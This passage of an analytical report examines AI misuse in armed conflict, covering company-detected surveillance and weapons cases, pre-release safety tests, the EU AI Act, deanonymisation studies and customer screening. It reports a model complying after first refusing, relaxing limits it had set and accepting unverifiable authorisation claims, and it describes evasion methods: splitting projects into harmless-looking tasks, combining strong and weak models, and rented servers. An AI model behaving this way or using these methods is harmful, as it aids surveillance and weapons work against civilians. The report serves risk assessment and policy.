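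The school strike falls outside both limits, because Minab is not in the United States and, if an officer approved the strike, the weapon was not fully autonomous. Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian calls would also have fallen outside a ban on domestic surveillance, whereas Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. The general-purpose model was used to help people choose targets abroad, and Anthropic knew and accepted both the customer and that purpose. An assessor reviewing Anthropic's terms in 2025 could have asked how the model would treat a building whose file was years out of date, and whether the military would have to tell Anthropic when something went wrong.

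## Misuse that AI companies detected after release

Anthropic can see much of what people ask Claude to do on its own service, though it could not see what Claude was doing inside a classified targeting system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts that the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026, some run by people who were building weapons or spying on civilians. OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024.

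The companies found these users after giving them access, so they did not catch the misuse beforehand in any of these cases. But the cases show how people misuse a general-purpose model in a conflict, which the fictional charity's team had to imagine.

### Spying with a coding assistant

The case that affects the most people comes from Mali, where the army has been fighting insurgents since 2012. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used the model in place of a team of engineers to build a surveillance platform. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can produce a dossier on the user of any phone number, recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and match people against the national biometric register. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some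 of these records, but the component that writes the dossiers no longer checks for one, at the Claude subscriber's request.

In Syria, a user aligned with the Chinese government looked for informants on Uyghur fighters. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, and some have joined the new Syrian army. The user had already copied conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups with other software. Claude sorted them into profiles of people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, disillusioned or separated from their families. The user particularly noted people with relatives still in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could put pressure on them. The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and played an Arabic-speaking expert to check the deception. Claude refused some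 requests, including help with covert interrogation.

Two Iranian units, which Anthropic links with high confidence to paramilitary security bodies, used 16 accounts between them. One unit built a browser add-on that posed as a prayer-times tool while it collected the identities of social media users. The other used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. A separate user linked to Iran used the mosaic effect to gather information on US warships, combining names from photo captions, transponder signals, satellite images and public websites that revealed movements. Warships are lawful targets in a war, so this work may have been legal.

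Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. But the expense of surveillance protects many people, because if a dossier takes an analyst a week, most people are not important enough to have one. A Chinese intelligence operation that monitors religious groups used to need many teams of analysts, and now a single office with an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month.

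### Weapons software

Anthropic's weapons chapter covers six cases, three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. The Yemeni users were working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km (roughly the distance from northern Yemen to Tel Aviv), and a family of other missiles. They used Claude to write, tune and test the software that steers a missile, running several copies at once, each with its own job, such as writing or reviewing code. They test-fired a rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

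A small team of Russian freelancers began developing a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026. They designed it so that an onboard language model could choose targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval. They trained the camera software on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but tested the swarm only in simulation. The team said its funders included Russia's defence ministry. Anthropic could not verify this and does not think the team was part of the state.

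A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software that ranks an opponent's radars and missile sites in the order to suppress them. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user in China had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and a third used it to gather intelligence on American microwave weapons.

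The second Russian case was about buying goods with both civilian and military uses rather than designing weapons. Someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and write emails that hid who the buyer was. The manager's briefings to the bureau's director openly described the aim as getting round European trade controls.

Anthropic says that the users who were developing weapons already had the expertise and the hardware. Claude mostly saved them time and staff, which is valuable to a small team or one cut off from suppliers by sanctions or a blockade. They all used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus rather than the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. A company that puts its strictest checks only on its newest model would therefore miss this kind of misuse.

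### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI has reported less about war. The nearest case in its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) is a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk were travelling. The user asked only for the proposal, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built the system. Less than a year later, the consultant in Mali was getting working software from Claude. Two cases do not make a trend, but they show that a customer of this kind wanted such a system and that one person could now build something like it.

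OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. This is police work, not war, but it is a rare case in which the company could see what happened after a refusal.

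The same publication covers accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-war Russian channel with about 1.4 million subscribers on Telegram. One user drafted plans for covert campaigns in Africa, including one for the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is fighting a rebellion in its east. The most ambitious plan had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no sign that the plans were carried out, but it found six tweets that the user had generated in one batch. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and was posted by an account with 827 followers. The AI's writing therefore seems to have mattered much less than who posted it.

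OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes no case from an armed conflict. However, one user asked ChatGPT to write a concept for an AI system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but did not explain how to collect it. The user could probably have got the same storage advice by asking about a shop's customer database.

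### Armed groups

The companies' reports contain far more about governments than about armed groups. Anthropic says only that the missile builders were in "northern Yemen". SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI, Anthropic Says* (2026) adds that the Houthis, an Iranian-backed rebel movement, control the area. It seems very unlikely that anyone there would develop a missile with a range of 2,000 km without the Houthis' consent, but Anthropic has not said that the users belonged to the movement.

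A second group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, fought the Iranian government from bases in Iraq in the 1980s and is now an exiled opposition movement. Anthropic linked it to a network of users, at least four of whom worked for the group's media outlets. The users had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and chat with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an imitation. The network analysed some 52,000 archived messages from such conversations and compiled detailed files on dozens of people inside Iran.

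The purpose was propaganda, but the files would be just as useful to Iran's security services. Someone in Tehran who confided in a friend is now recorded in an opposition group's archive without their consent. A leak would pose much the same danger as a leak of the Red Cross's files on missing people.

UN officials describe a wider problem, but in general terms. In February 2026 Alexandre Zouev, the acting head of the UN's counter-terrorism office, said that terrorist groups increasingly use AI "particularly for the radicalisation and recruitment of people", according to UN News (2026). Speakers at the Security Council listed advanced AI, cryptocurrency and drones among the tools of the Islamic State group, the United Nations reported. Such warnings are of little use to an assessor because they do not identify which tasks the AI did or whether it made a difference. The small number of company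 cases does not show that armed groups rarely use AI, because a group that fears surveillance has good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs.

### Projects split into harmless pieces

Claude refused many requests, including nine of the ten openly malicious ones from an Iranian user who was developing malware. The safeguards worked less well when the same user broke the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks. The Yemeni and Russian teams also spread their projects over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. Claude refused the two Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people but helped with much of the software for doing it. In another case, Claude refused to write a police report on suppressing unrest, then complied when the user asked again, and named ten private citizens for "control".

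An individual request often shows no sign of misuse. Anthropic says that procurement for weapons is particularly hard to spot because a price enquiry or a tender document looks mundane. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and looks for patterns in a user's behaviour. A company therefore gets clear evidence only by combining many sessions, which it must first retain. Anthropic's chapter on biology describes a platform that served researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable and hid its requests by using a service that retained no data.

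OpenAI and Anthropic give little detail about what first drew their attention to the misuse. Anthropic usually credits "internal investigations". Some leads came from other companies. A lead from Meta took OpenAI to a Russian operation in Africa, and a tip from OpenAI took Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya. Some users had got much further than others before the companies acted.

| Case | How far the work had got | What the ban left behind |
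|---|---|---|
| Profiling of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Pilot stage | No sign of later stages being used on real targets |
| Russian drone swarm | Simulation, with code on real circuit boards | The code in the team's own files |
| Yemeni rocket | One apparently failed test | An offline simulation toolkit |
| Malian phone platform | Installed with the intelligence service | The whole platform |

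The case in the first row had the best result. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026 and linked it to a commercial surveillance company, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The ban came too late to stop S2T from testing its methods but apparently early enough to protect the people S2T meant to profile. A ban after three months can be nearly as good as a refusal on the first day if the user needs a year to finish, but it is nearly useless if the user needs only a day.

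### Models that run out of sight

The Malian platform runs on models installed on local machines, so closing the consultant's account stopped further design work but did not shut down the platform. The Chinese researcher had also connected the targeting software to a model on an internal network. According to Klein, some users move to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards become too much trouble. The police user in OpenAI's February cases wrote that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this.

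These users seem to have used a closed model to help write software or polish documents, and a local model for data they wanted to keep private. If that is the usual pattern, a company has a chance to notice the project only while the user is building it. That chance will shrink as open-weight models get better at coding. Open-weight models had not replaced closed ones by mid-2026, when people apparently working for Chinese government clients were still getting around OpenAI's block on China to use ChatGPT. OpenAI could not say why they preferred it.

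Armed forces were interested in open-weight models before the current generation existed. Anthropic found signs that the researcher behind the Taiwan scenario was linked to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers connected to the same academy had turned Meta's open-weight model Llama into a question-answering tool for military use. Meta's terms prohibited this, but the researchers had downloaded the model, so Meta had no account to close. Days later Meta said that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The Chinese tool was built on a small, old model and is now mainly useful as evidence of this early interest.

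Almost everything the companies report about local models comes from users who also used Claude or ChatGPT and revealed their use of local models there. A military unit that used only open-weight models would appear in neither company's reports, and the model's maker could not report on the unit either, because the maker has no logs.

### What selected cases can show

A published case can show that a kind of misuse is possible and that somebody tried it, but not how common it is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and OpenAI calls its Chinese cases a "limited snapshot". If Anthropic published half of the weapons cases it found, and found half of those that existed, its six published cases would represent 24. If it published a tenth and found a tenth, they would represent 600. Conventional weapons are a new category in Anthropic's threat reports, which may mean that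 more people are building them with Claude or that Anthropic has begun looking for such cases.

The selection of cases also depends on what the companies count as misuse. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, so a weapons developer there breaks its rules by using Claude at all. A military customer with a contract is allowed to use it, and the companies' reports leave out work such as the planning and targeting support that, according to The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026), Claude gave US Central Command. A reader who took the published cases as representative of AI use in war would wrongly conclude that mostly America's opponents use it.

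Outsiders cannot check most of the attributions, because only the AI company has the logs. Anthropic grades its confidence. It is fairly sure that the operation in Syria served the Chinese government, but has low confidence that a contractor was behind it. Some cases have outside support. The S2T case closely matches a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023, and OpenAI found the Takaichi campaign's hashtag on several social media sites.

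The users' own claims need similar caution. A police officer writing a status report for a superior, or a freelancer seeking money from a ministry, has reason to exaggerate. The companies have interests too, since each report is publicity for their monitoring, and OpenAI uses its reports to argue for what it calls "democratic AI". The most believable passages are therefore the embarrassing ones, where Anthropic admits that Claude gave in or that the platform in Mali survived the ban.

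### What an assessor could have predicted

Most of the people these users targeted were easy to predict. Anthropic notes that nearly all the surveillance operations went after the same exiles and dissidents those governments had always pursued. The Malian platform's link to a national biometric register is the kind of change in purpose that people feared in Afghanistan. Its phone records are the same kind of data that the officer in the invented front-line town used to find dialysis patients. An assessor who had read about Bangladesh would have expected a government to want the names of people who had fled, and could have guessed that it would use their relatives against them.

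The Yemeni case was also foreseeable, although from evidence about arms rather than aid. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 missile and drone parts, some with many other uses, that investigators documented after seizures in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. A US official told The War Zone that the Houthis assemble and test weapons, often fail, and learn from their failures. A company that read this evidence in 2025 could have expected missile builders in Houthi territory to try a coding assistant, and to return to it after a failed launch. Anthropic's rules already banned weapons development, and the company has since added filters to detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives.

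The kind of help Claude gave was newer. According to Anthropic, Claude was mainly used in Mali to design the software that collects and uses the data, so mapping the data Claude handled would have missed most of the danger. An assessor who looked at the capability instead would have found that one consultant could now do the work of an engineering department. But the same is true of a consultant building a hospital's records system, so that finding would not have identified the dangerous customer.

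Translation falls somewhere in between. Armies had used machines to read intercepted messages for years, but it was new for someone who spoke no Arabic to be coached through a conversation of several days in a local dialect. The designers of a translation service might have considered who would be listening in without thinking that someone could use it to pose as a friend.

Even a correct prediction of the drone swarm would have been difficult to act on. Russian developers were an obvious risk, and Anthropic already blocked access from Russia. The team got around the block with rented servers and used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

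## What AI developers check before release

Anthropic ran safety tests on all the models that the missile builders in Yemen and the consultant in Mali used. But it runs those tests before a model has any customers, and it gives most weight to dangers other than war.

AI companies report on their testing in a system card, which they usually publish with a new model. They also have safety frameworks, which are standing policies on which test results would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. The companies write both documents themselves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares how transparent and verifiable the system cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but does not evaluate the models.

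### The dangers that can delay a release

Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the minimum capability it would need to cause that harm. Google calls this threshold a critical capability level. Its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro lists the areas it assessed: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also lists exploratory work on misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind (2025) has since updated its announcement of the framework to add "tracked capability levels" in certain areas from April 2026.

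The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is the company's first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy focuses on chemical and biological weapons, AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment.

None of these frameworks has a threshold for surveillance or for choosing targets in a war. Google says it handles risks outside its framework through other practices, in line with its AI Principles. But in February 2025 it removed from those principles a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violates international norms.

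There is a reasonable case for leaving surveillance out of capability thresholds. Thresholds suit dangers that begin when a model can do something new, but armies were using machines to translate phone calls long before chatbots existed. A model that can match two spreadsheets already has much of what a surveillance platform needs, so models released years ago would exceed any threshold. The danger depends more on who the customer is and what data they hold, which developers can't learn by testing a model.

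The drawback is that a bad result on surveillance has no fixed consequence. Thresholds don't remove judgement either. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Anthropic's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and calls the company's threshold decisions ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most turn out well. But thresholds do at least require somebody to make the decision and defend it in public.

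### How Anthropic tests for surveillance

Anthropic tests for surveillance, along with drugs, self-harm and other subjects covered by its rules for users. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes these tests.

Testers send the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and measure how often it does not help. The rate was 94.67% for the model on its own, as a programmer would reach it, and 99.53% on Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt (standing instructions the company adds to every conversation) includes safety guidance. The model on its own therefore gave harmful help about 11 times as often. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra filters and monitoring it uses in production, and it grades strictly, so real users should get less harmful help than in these tests. The gap still matters for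 conflict misuse because somebody building a surveillance platform is more likely to use a programming tool than a chat window.

The requests are in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. French and Arabic are useful for Mali and Yemen, but Persian, Burmese and Hebrew are missing.

Anthropic also tests its models in longer conversations. Its policy experts describe a fictional user's aims and tactics, another Claude model plays that user, and graders judge whether the tested model behaved properly throughout. Anthropic substantially revised its set of conversations about tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, to keep up with how adversaries behave. In one test, the fictional user asked for a taxonomy for profiling people and then asked the model to sort social media posts into it. The model wrote the taxonomy but refused to sort the posts.

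Anthropic presents this as an improvement because the model distinguished an idea from its use on real cases. But it would do little to protect the people who wrote the posts, because sorting posts into ready-made categories is easy enough for an open-weight model on a laptop.

Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance, although its overall results were comparable. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that this model also did worse on surveillance than its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic released both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. For Mythos 5.1, it said that the chat site's system prompt and its production safeguards helped make up the difference.

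Reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 conversations found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set. In a separate audit, it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This is a particular problem with armies and intelligence services, because an officer may well have the authority he claims and may still be looking for refugees.

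The Fable 5.1 card also introduced a set of conversations on influence operations, some of which involve profiling dissidents and activists. The fictional user asks for ordinary things, such as debugging code or classifying posts, and gradually reveals a deceptive purpose, which is close to what the Iranian units did with Claude. Partial help counts as a failure. The set has 16 scenarios with only ten conversations each, so a model that fails one time in ten would pass all ten conversations in a scenario about a third of the time.

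Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caution was about tests of the model's own conduct, but it also applies to tests for misuse.

The table compares harms from earlier sections with the nearest tests in Anthropic's cards, which describe this kind of testing in the most detail.

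| Harm | Nearest test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Files on dissidents and exiles | Conversations about profiling activists | A user who never reveals the purpose |
| Software that follows phones | Conversations about tracking and surveillance | Coding work that looks ordinary throughout |
| Covert campaigns on social media | Simulated influence campaigns | Real audiences |
| Transcribing intercepted calls | No section of its own | Who made the recordings |
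| Choosing targets | No section of its own | A military customer with a contract |

### Harm made of innocent tasks

Tests like these work only if something in the conversation looks suspicious. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on software with known flaws. The safeguards blocked the testers when they stated their objective.

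The testers got further in ten sessions where they split the job into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility, and never showed the model the target. Six of the sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got one with the help of a less capable model, which supplied the crucial harmful steps. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) had already described this method, in which a strong model that tends to refuse harmful requests does the difficult harmless work and a weaker model that refuses less often does the easy harmful work.

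Anthropic replies that weaker models could probably have produced comparable results unaided. If so, splitting the job got the testers past the safeguards but gained them little. That defence works less well for surveillance, where most of the value is in the harmless pieces. Suppose somebody sends a model the following requests over two weeks, each in a new conversation:

- Load a phone company's log files into a database.
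- Match two lists of names that clerks have spelt differently.
- Flag numbers that connect to the same mast at the same time every week.
- Put the results on a map.
- Write a one-page report on each number.

A health ministry tracing people exposed to tuberculosis could need every one of these capabilities, and so could an officer looking for dialysis patients from the hills. The two uses differ only when the real records are loaded, and neither the ministry nor the officer needs a model to do that.

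Each request would also count as benign in Anthropic's tests, so a model that refused one would lose marks for excessive caution. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign requests in those tests. That is good for the health ministry, but better training on single requests would not change what the officer gets.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which includes the leading models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how a company can meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the voluntary code, and Meta refused. The duties apply whether or not a developer signs.

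The code's chapter on safety and security requires a company to write a safety framework, identify each model's systemic risks, test for them, and decide beforehand how much risk it will accept. The company must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release and report serious incidents afterwards, within ten days if someone has died. The ten days start only when the company learns that its model was involved, so the rule depends on how much the company knows about the model's use.

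A company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Surveillance is not one of them, but the company must also consider whether its model poses other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to privacy and from the concentration of power. An assessor could therefore justify examining wartime surveillance.

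But developers could easily conclude from the Act's definition of systemic risk that no assessment is necessary. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The Malian platform would be unlikely to meet either condition, since older models can write much of the same software and the people it tracks live in Africa.

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever the supplier or user is. Under the recitals, which explain how to read the Act, a product sold for both civilian and military purposes stays within the rules, but if a civilian product is later put to military use, that use falls outside them. A European version of the invented speech-translation company would therefore have to follow the Act when it sold to the medical charity,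 but the Act would not govern the army's use of the same service on intercepted calls. Police work is not excluded, so the rules for a phone-tracking system could depend on whether a police force or an intelligence service runs it.

The exclusion covers AI systems, meaning finished products, while the code covers the models inside them. A defence contract alone therefore does not exempt a developer from its duties on a general-purpose model. But those duties concern the four risks and any others the company adds, and do not require it to examine how a particular army uses the model.

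The EU had legal reasons for the exclusion. Its member states remain responsible for their own national security, and the laws of war already apply to their forces. Most states have also agreed, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. But a translation service is not obviously a weapon, and an army could use one in targeting without such a review.

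### Experiments in identifying people

The mosaic effect is easier to test than most dangers in a war because researchers can use people whose identities they know, hide those identities, and count how often a model recovers them.

In *Beyond Memorization*, the first well-known experiment with language models, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected the public comments of 520 Reddit users and labelled by hand what the comments revealed about each person's location, age, income and other attributes. They then asked models to guess these attributes. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three was right about 95% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Most of the clues were unintentional. For example, a writer who mentions waiting to make a "hook turn" in traffic is probably in Melbourne. After the researchers ran the comments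 through a commercial anonymisation tool, GPT-4 still got about half of the locations right.

Those models guessed attributes but did not name anyone. By 2026, models could often name people too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real identities. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the profiles to an AI agent with internet access. The agent correctly named about two thirds of the users, and nine in ten of the names it gave were right.

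The researchers then tested the mosaic effect directly on two databases of ordinary text about the same people, with no names in either. A model first extracted details that could help identify each person. A search by meaning rather than exact words then found likely matches in the other database, and a model compared the best candidates and rejected the doubtful ones. The test data included forum users and their LinkedIn profiles, and Reddit users whose histories the researchers had split in two. At best, the method found 68% of the true matches, with nine in ten of its answers correct. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy, because such methods needed structured data, such as film ratings.

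There has been a similar change in locating photographs, although the studies used different pictures, so their results do not establish a trend. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a specialised system that placed just over 40% of street-level photographs within 25 km of where they were taken. In *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, came within a mile 60% of the time, on a small sample of 50 photographs. Not every place is as easy to locate. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay and colleagues, 2025), the best models had median errors of just under 300 km on street images from around the world.

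In September 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V, its first widely available model that could read images, reported a test of geolocation. So developers have known for years to measure this ability before release. But their frameworks still don't set a threshold at which geolocation ability would be considered dangerous and require action.

### What this means for "anonymised" aid data

The people in these experiments were easy targets, since the Hacker News users wrote a lot, mostly in English, and had not tried to hide. The agent would find very little about a farmer in a displacement camp who has never posted anything online. Local aid workers, journalists, activists and relatives abroad are more exposed, and they are often the people an armed group most wants to find.

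A government can also match an aid agency's records with its own population register and phone logs, which are much better data than the public profiles the researchers matched with forum posts. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. A case note that mentions a clinic visit, a funeral and two food distributions may contain four such places and times.

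The closest parallel to aid data is the set of interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. It interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they use AI, removed identifying details and released the transcripts for research, much as an aid agency might publish interviews with refugees. Within weeks, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 interviews in which scientists discussed their published work and used ordinary AI tools to link six of them to particular publications. Lermen and colleagues also identified some of the participants. Anthropic had good reason to anonymise the interviews well, and more expertise than any charity.

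The usual protections for survey data, such as age brackets, work on columns. They miss identifying details in free text, like a mention of a hook turn, which can suggest that the writer lives in Melbourne. An agency that wants to publish complaints, interview transcripts or case notes should assume that a model can identify some of the people in them, even after staff remove every name. A count of complaints by subject would often serve the same purpose as publishing the text. Photographs of a clinic's interior would often do as well as ones that show the hill behind it, which could reveal the clinic's location.

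An agency can also test its data before release by asking a model to identify the people in it. The model should run on the agency's own machines, so that the test doesn't upload the records the agency is trying to protect. If the model succeeds, the agency has a clear reason not to publish. If it fails, the data may still be unsafe to release, because a better model could later identify people and nobody can recall a published file.

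Wrong matches are dangerous too. Suppose a security service has 1,000 unnamed records, and its own files cover everyone in them. At the best rates in the experiment, it would identify 680 people correctly and 76 wrongly. That precision is excellent by academic standards, but soldiers might visit the 76 misidentified people about something they never said.

### Screening customers

Testing a model cannot show who will use it, so developers also have to look at their customers. Some already do this for their most dangerous capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities only to a group of testers at first. These restrictions would not stop someone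 from matching phone logs with a population register, because the ordinary version of a model can do that.

Screening everyone is much harder than vetting a few applicants. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, 20 of which belong to people misusing it in a conflict. An automatic screen catches 80% of the misusers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Staff then review each flagged account and keep the flag on 90% of the misusers and 2% of the others.

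| | Misusers | Legitimate users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the screen | 16 | 499 | 515 |
| Still flagged after review | 14 | 10 | 24 |

A screen that is right about 80% of misusers and 95% of legitimate users flags 515 accounts, of which only 16, or 3%, belong to misusers. Legitimate users so outnumber misusers that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If the company closed every flagged account without a review, it would cut off about 31 legitimate users for each misuser. A review raises the share of misusers among the accounts still flagged to nearly 60%, but it wrongly clears two misusers. Together with the four the screen missed, six of the original 20 stay on the service.

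The result depends heavily on how many misusers there are, which nobody knows. If there were two in 10,000 rather than 20, the same screen and reviewers would end up with about 11 flagged accounts, and only one or two would be misusers. A company whose reviewers clear almost everyone may conclude that the screen is broken, when misuse may just be rare.

At half an hour per account, the 515 reviews would also take about 260 hours, or more than six weeks of one person's work. A service with ten million accounts and the same rates would need about 140 people working full time for a year to review every flagged account once. A large AI company could pay for that, but would find it harder to recruit 140 people who can tell a Malian health survey from a Malian intelligence file.

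The six missed accounts will probably belong mostly to users who prepared for screening, as the Russian drone team did with its rented servers and accounts full of ordinary freelance work.

### Who pays for the errors

Aid agencies are more likely than other legitimate users to attract suspicion, a difference the example has so far left out. They work in war zones, write in the languages of the people fighting, and upload lists of names, injuries and places. Judged only by how they use an AI system, a charity tracing missing people and a lawyer collecting evidence of war crimes both look a lot like an intelligence service searching for people.

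Suppose 200 of the 9,980 legitimate accounts belong to aid agencies, journalists and investigators, and that the screen flags 80 of them (40%) and 419 of the others, which keeps the total at 499. Reviewers find the first group harder to judge, so they wrongly keep the flag on eight of the 80, but on only two of the 419. The totals in the table stay the same, so a company that reported only its overall error rate would not notice that one in 25 of the aid agencies, journalists and investigators loses the service, compared with about one in 5,000 of the other legitimate users.

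Losing a chatbot for a week would only annoy most customers, but in the invented clinics, if the charity had chosen the cloud version, doctors would suddenly have been unable to understand their patients. A company can limit the damage by asking users to explain their work before it closes their accounts, and by leaving a translation service running while it checks. This also gives someone who is misusing the service more time, so it makes most sense when the suspected harm would develop slowly and people urgently need the service.

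Aid agencies could instead register with the company in advance, and the screen could treat them more leniently. This would help large international organisations most. A small local group may have no registration papers because the government it monitors refuses to issue them, and a women's organisation under the Taliban might be in danger if it had any. Misusers would also have a good reason to pose as charities, as somebody already has by making fake copies of the World Food Programme's registration page. And the company would hold a list of which aid organisations work in which war zone, which an assessor at any of those organisations would classify as sensitive.

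Screening for hidden misusers also does not help when an army signs up under its own name, because the company already knows who the customer is.
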